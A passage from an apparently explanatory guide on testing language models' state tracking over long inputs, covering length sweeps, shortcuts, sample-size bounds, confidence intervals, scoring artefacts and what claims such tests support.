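One possible reason is that too few models could do the task. If nearly all of them are guessing, their scores differ mostly by chance and can't correlate strongly with other scores. Another possible reason is that the updates are of different kinds. An edit to a file mostly replaces old text with new text, as at level 2 of StateBench, whereas swapping cups belongs to level 4. With 23 models, a correlation also has to be above about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance.

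The stronger correlations are also hard to interpret. Performance on code tracking correlated with performance on predicting chess moves and forecasting world events, which have little obvious connection with following edits. A general difference between strong and weak models could produce all of these correlations, and Yen and colleagues, unlike Dai and Fan, did not control for it.

LEAPS also restricts models in ways that real projects usually don't. The researchers told them not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, and limited reasoning models to about 16,000 extra tokens for thinking. Some ran out while working through the swaps one by one, though doubling the limit generally did not help. In a real project, a coding agent could open a file to check its current contents.

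### Long projects despite failed sweeps

GPT-6 Astra can finish a week's work, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the same generation, fall to chance on StateBench's harder levels within 64,000 tokens. A model does not need to track every kind of state over long inputs to complete long projects. It can store values in files, run programs and look things up again, so failing a long-input test without tools is not a good reason to expect it to fail at software work.

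Some failures in projects could still have the same cause as failures in sweeps. An agent may need to remember which explanations for a bug it has ruled out, and its files may not record this. Dai and Fan suggest that even good notes might not be enough, because the model has to reread them at every step, and whatever limits its counting may also limit how much it can combine at once. They propose testing this by varying the size of an agent's log.

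Their evidence beyond correlation is weak. They had two models do a second task while counting, to test whether both tasks used a shared ability. Following a chain of links cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value, while other text of similar length had little effect. Applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but a similar grid that required no work cut it to 91%, and the difference between the two was too small to be reliable. Even the clear result with Claude might mean only that one task distracted the model from the other.

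Across 24 models, those that counted further tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by METR's time horizon, even after Dai and Fan adjusted for differences in general capability. This correlation doesn't show that one ability depends on the other, and it can't be used to convert a count of 200 items into a number of working hours. To find out whether counting matters for long work, researchers would have to improve counting in one model without changing its other abilities, then measure its time horizon again.

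## How to design a length test and read its result

Most people who rely on a model can't retrain it or examine its internal states, but they can test it on the task and lengths they need. Designing such a test involves several choices, and a wrong one can make the model look much better or worse than it is.

In an invented example, a model reads a list of commands for a dial with ten positions, 0 to 9, and has to give the dial's final position. Each command either sets the dial ("set to 7") or turns it forward ("turn by 5"), with 0 following 9. The commands "set to 7, turn by 5, turn by 4" move the dial to 7, then 2, then 6, so the correct answer is 6.

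### State the rule and the shortcuts

The tester first writes the rule as a program that supplies the correct answers. For the dial, the program finds the last "set", adds the turns after it and keeps the last digit.

Next, the tester lists easier procedures that would often give the same answers. One is to read only the last ten commands. If half the commands in a random list are "set", only about one list in 1,024 has no "set" among its last ten. The shortcut is right at least 99.9% of the time on random lists of any length, so making the lists longer would not expose it. The test needs lists on which the shortcut fails, such as lists with 20 turns after the last "set". The tester should report the scores on these lists separately, because an average that included many ordinary lists would hide them.

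The answer format can add its own shortcuts. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*, changed the length of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but not the questions. A small Qwen2.5 model's score ranged from 36 to 89, and models tended to prefer longer wrong options. Asking for the dial's position without giving answer options avoids this problem.

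Testing the parts of the rule separately also helps, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Some problems could ask only for the last "set", and others could give a starting position and a list of turns. If the model fails on the full task, these scores help show which part it gets wrong.

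### Vary one length at a time

A list of dial commands has several lengths: the total number of commands, the number of turns after the last "set", and the distance back to that "set". Random lists vary mainly in the total number of commands. On average, only one turn follows the last "set", however long the list is.

With a second dial, a test can vary the number of turns of dial A alone. Suppose every list has 1,200 commands, and the last "set" for dial A is always command 200. Of the 1,000 commands after it, a chosen number turn dial A and the rest turn dial B. If accuracy falls as the turns of dial A increase, neither the length of the text nor the distance back to the "set" can explain it. A separate test can keep the number of turns of dial A fixed and vary the length of the text.

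Ready-made problem generators often change several quantities together. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a collection of generators for logic and planning problems, gives each generator a single "difficulty knob" that can control proof depth, the number of variables and the length of a plan. This is convenient for training, but if performance falls as the knob is turned up, the decline does not show which quantity caused it. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, also point out that difficulty usually doesn't rise steadily with a generator's settings. A tester should set the chosen length directly where possible and record the other quantities for each problem.

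### Choose the range

When testers know the range of lengths a model was trained on, they should first test lengths within that range, to check that the model has learned the short cases, and then test lengths well beyond it. Testing up to twice the training length may not be enough, since one of the StateBench transformers stayed accurate to roughly ten times its training length before failing.

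For a deployed model with an unknown training range, the sweep should continue until the model fails or reaches the greatest length that anyone will need. Roughly doubling the length each time locates the region of failure with few tests, and closer spacing can then show how quickly accuracy falls. To check the effect of wide spacing, Dai and Fan refitted their counting results using only every fifth length, and the estimated limit typically moved by just two items.

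A sweep should continue past the first mistake, which is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan stop once they have found a boundary and the 95% interval for accuracy beyond it is entirely below one half. They also stop if ten replies in a row contain no readable number, but then they report a lower bound instead of a limit. Anyone who stops for lack of money or time should also report a lower bound.

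### Check that the model could succeed

Every problem needs a solution that fits in the model's output along with any reasoning. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) automates both checks for 44 kinds of generated problem. For puzzles that can have several answers, its software finds all the valid ones, discards any puzzle that has none, and accepts any valid answer from the model. It also estimates how many tokens a solution will take. If the problem and its solution would use more than 85% of the model's token limit, the software makes the problem about a fifth smaller and checks again.

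In a length test, two models with different output limits may receive problems of different sizes, so the tester has to report the sizes used. For models limited to about 32,000 output tokens, Srivastava and colleagues stop the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, so their test can't find the size at which a model that solves eight disks starts to fail.

If the output limit is too low, a model can appear to fail at lengths it can handle. In a side experiment, Dai and Fan limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 128 output tokens. The model wrote out its counting in prose until it ran out of space, and its apparent counting capacity was between 39 and 65, depending on the answer format. With the usual limit of 8,192 tokens, its capacity was between 320 and 424.

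### Fix the conditions before the final run

A different separator can greatly change how far a model counts, so the tester should repeat the sweep in several formats, for example with the dial commands written as sentences, as code and as table rows. The rule is the same in each, so large differences between formats are part of the result.

Whether a test should allow reasoning and tools depends on how people will use the model. GPT-5's overall accuracy on BeyondBench fell by about 17% without tools, and GPT-5 nano's fell by about 44%. A model with Python could solve the dial task at any length with a few lines of code, so the result would mainly show whether it writes and runs the right program.

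Prompts often need adjusting before a model does a task as intended. The international network's guide recommends adjusting them on problems that aren't in the final test; otherwise the prompt may suit only the problems used to refine it. For a length test, these practice problems should also cover the whole range of lengths. A prompt that demands an immediate one-digit answer might work well on three turns but prevent the model from keeping a written total on 300.

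A test report should include the model version, the company serving the model, the reasoning setting, the token limit and the exact prompt. The company matters because some companies run the same model with a shorter context window or less precise arithmetic.

### How many problems

Suppose a model gets 50 out of 50 ten-step problems right. If its true failure rate on such problems were f, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be (1 − f)^50. The 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

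(1 − f)^50 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of problems, here 6%. The same calculation applies to safety tests. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give harmful answers to up to 0.57% of such prompts.

A problem with 1,000 steps contains 100 stretches of ten. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and the model never recovers from one, its success rate at 1,000 steps is (1 − f)^100. At the upper bound for f, that is 0.05², or 0.25%. The model may do much better than this, but 50 perfect scores can't rule out a success rate that low.

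To support a success rate of at least 50% at 1,000 steps, the tester has to show that f is no more than 1 − 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.69%. The number of flawless problems required is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f),

rounded up, which gives 433. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula as a rule for deciding when an event that has not yet occurred is rare enough to ignore.

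| Ten-step problems, all correct | Highest likely failure rate | Lowest likely success at 100 steps | Lowest likely success at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | almost zero |
| 50 | 5.8% | 55% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 74% | 5% |
| 433 | 0.69% | 93% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 97% | 74% |

The top row has the sample size used in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which made simple tasks longer or more complex until leading models of the time failed. Twenty problems per setting are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but far too few to justify extrapolating from a perfect score.

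Under these assumptions, only the total number of flawless steps matters. The 433 short problems contain 4,330 steps, and five flawless runs of 1,000 steps contain 5,000. The five long runs also support a success rate of at least 55% at 1,000 steps without any assumption about how mistakes on short problems relate to mistakes on long ones. Testing long problems directly therefore makes more sense when they can be generated and scored. The tester should still expect some failures, since even a model that succeeds on 80% of long problems has a one-in-three chance of getting five in a row right.

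### When the extrapolation fails

The calculation can be wrong in either direction. The model may make more mistakes per step on long problems, as many models did in the experiments on running totals and copying. In that case, even 433 short problems solved without a mistake would not support a prediction of 50% success on 1,000-step problems.

Mistakes may also depend on particular values. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated roughly 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In another problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

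If the short problems never include such a value, the bound does not apply to long problems that include one. This is easy to avoid for the dial, because ten positions and nine possible turns make only 90 combinations. Fifty random ten-step problems contain 500 turns, so the chance of missing a given combination is about 0.4%. Short tests are therefore good at checking the individual steps of a small rule like this one.

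If the difficult value instead stays the same throughout a problem, the formula can underestimate accuracy on long problems. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of problems and solves the rest. It scores 95% at any length, but extrapolating from its ten-step score would give 0.6% at 1,000 steps.

Measuring very rare failures with random tests takes many answers, about ten million to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed for the same precision by up to 156 times. Their method learns which values tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. On one problem, after majority voting, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for a Qwen model. Both models would score about 100% on an ordinary test. If failures were independent,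 gpt-oss-20b would get all of a chain of 1,000 such problems right 78% of the time, and the Qwen model 54% of the time.

### Which interval to use

The usual standard error for an accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is zero for a perfect score, however few problems the test has. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on this formula are generally too narrow for small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Its lower end is slightly below the 94.2% implied by the earlier calculation because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions.

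Repeating the same problems is different from adding new ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running 50 dial lists ten times each gives 500 answers and a precise estimate of accuracy on those 50 lists, but a claim about dial lists in general still rests on a sample of only 50. A few repeats help separate slips from consistent errors. After that, new lists are usually a better use of effort.

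### Scores that make a decline look sudden

Exact-match scoring can make a small, steady drop in step accuracy look like a collapse, for example when a model copies strings and its error rate per symbol rises in proportion to their length.

| Symbols in the string | Symbols copied correctly | Strings copied without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 78% |
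| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

The last column matters for copying account numbers, because a single wrong digit makes a number useless. To find out whether the model has a copying procedure, a reader also needs the middle column, which shows no sign that the procedure suddenly stopped working. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking apparent jumps with a continuous score where possible, and looking at easy and hard problems separately.

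Some jumps remain after this check. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested addition networks on sums longer than those in training. It replaced exact match with a score based on the network's worst prediction for any token of the correct answer. Networks trained with different random seeds still fell into separate groups, so the scoring threshold alone did not cause the difference.

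Partial credit is not always a good substitute for exact match. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a score based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one. On a word-unscrambling task, this score separated easy questions from hard ones poorly and correlated only weakly with exact match. It is therefore safest to report exact match alongside step accuracy, which has a clear meaning when the model writes its intermediate states.

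### An average, a curve or a boundary

Two invented models, D and E, each try 50 dial lists at five different lengths. The table gives their accuracy with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Turns after the last "set" | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% (93–100) | 76% (63–86) |
| 20 | 100% (93–100) | 68% (54–79) |
| 40 | 96% (87–99) | 60% (46–72) |
| 80 | 4% (1–13) | 52% (39–65) |
| 160 | 0% (0–7) | 44% (31–58) |
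| Average | 60% | 60% |

Both have the same average, although D is much better at 40 turns and much worse at 80. An average also depends on the mix of lengths. If a benchmark had 90 lists with 10 turns and 10 lists with 160, D would probably score about 90% while failing every long list.

The curve with its intervals is the most useful of the three, because readers can look up the length they need and see how uncertain the result is. It also shows which lengths the tester skipped. The table doesn't show where between 40 and 80 turns D starts to fail, or whether it fails gradually.

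A fitted boundary is useful for comparing many models. The method Dai and Fan used for counting places D's boundary between 40 and 80 turns. E has no boundary, because two separate accuracies fit its results only slightly better than one. Reporting a boundary for E would suggest a sudden change that the data do not support.

Someone who needs 99% accuracy should look at the curve and stay well below the boundary, because the boundary is not a safe working length. The interval around a boundary can also be misleadingly narrow. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single counting scan gave a boundary of 320, with an interval from 315 to 320, but five later scans gave boundaries between 370 and 424. The interval reflected only how well the boundary fitted that one scan and did not account for variation between scans.

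### What generated problems fix

A program that creates new problems on demand makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the exact test. BeyondBench draws on more than 10^15 possible problems for most of its tasks. Generating new problems works less well when they are very short, because there are so few of them. Changing the wording adds less variety than it may seem. There are 15,600 ways to label the three pegs in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with different letters, but none of them changes the solution.

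Srivastava and colleagues say that their method protects only against memorising exact problems. They consider a general strategy learned from similar problems to be real learning. That is reasonable if the strategy is the rule, but a model can also learn a shortcut from similar problems, and new problems of the same kind will not expose it.

A new problem may also lie inside the training range, because developers now train models on generated problems. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) provides more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty for this purpose. Faro and colleagues adjust the generator's settings during training to focus on problems the model solves only some of the time, so the problems get harder as the model improves.

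Testing a model on a kind of problem it never saw in training is a stronger check. *RLVE* (2025) criticises an earlier study because its test problems might have come from generators that the model had trained on, and it tests its own models on new generators. An outside tester usually can't find out which generators a company has used, but can invent a rule and keep it private. The tester still won't know what range of lengths the model was trained on for similar rules.

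### What to claim

A claim should name the lengths, format and conditions of the test. For model D, tested without tools, these would be reasonable:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Short test | "The model was right on all 50 random lists with 10 turns. Its failure rate on such lists is probably below 5.8%. The test included no longer lists." |
| Sweep within a stated range | "At 10, 20 and 40 turns, the model was right on at least 48 of 50 lists. The test did not find its limit." |
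| Sweep to failure | "The model was right on 48 of 50 lists with 40 turns and 2 of 50 with 80. In this format, it goes from mostly right to mostly wrong somewhere between those lengths." |

None of these results supports the claim that the model "has learned to track a dial". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that more abstract conclusions need stronger evidence. Here, that means testing the model in several formats and on lists where the shortcuts fail. If the tester knows that training stopped at 10 turns, the second result is also evidence of length generalisation up to 40 turns. Otherwise, it only shows how the model performs at those lengths.

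Applying the test result to practical use takes further evidence. A score on invented lists may be accurate, and a study may correctly find that real machine logs contain about 40 turns, but the model could still fail on those logs if they use another format or contain misprints. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that a conclusion drawn from combining studies can be wrong even when each study is right about what it measured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that a single run should not be presented as proof of reliable capability, because results vary between runs.

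A failed test calls for similar caution. The model may have stopped too early, run out of tokens, struggled with the format or lacked a tool that its users will have. The connection to the model can also fail. Dai and Fan found a provider that returned server errors marked as successful replies, so a test program that didn't check for these errors would have recorded them as blank answers from the model. Reading a sample of the failed answers usually reveals such problems.

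If 30 of model D's 48 failures at 80 turns were unfinished answers, the tester should report that the model gave 2 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and 30 unfinished ones within the 8,192-token limit. Before concluding that the model can't handle 80 turns, the tester should raise the limit and try another format. If the model then succeeds on new lists, the test conditions were limiting the first result.
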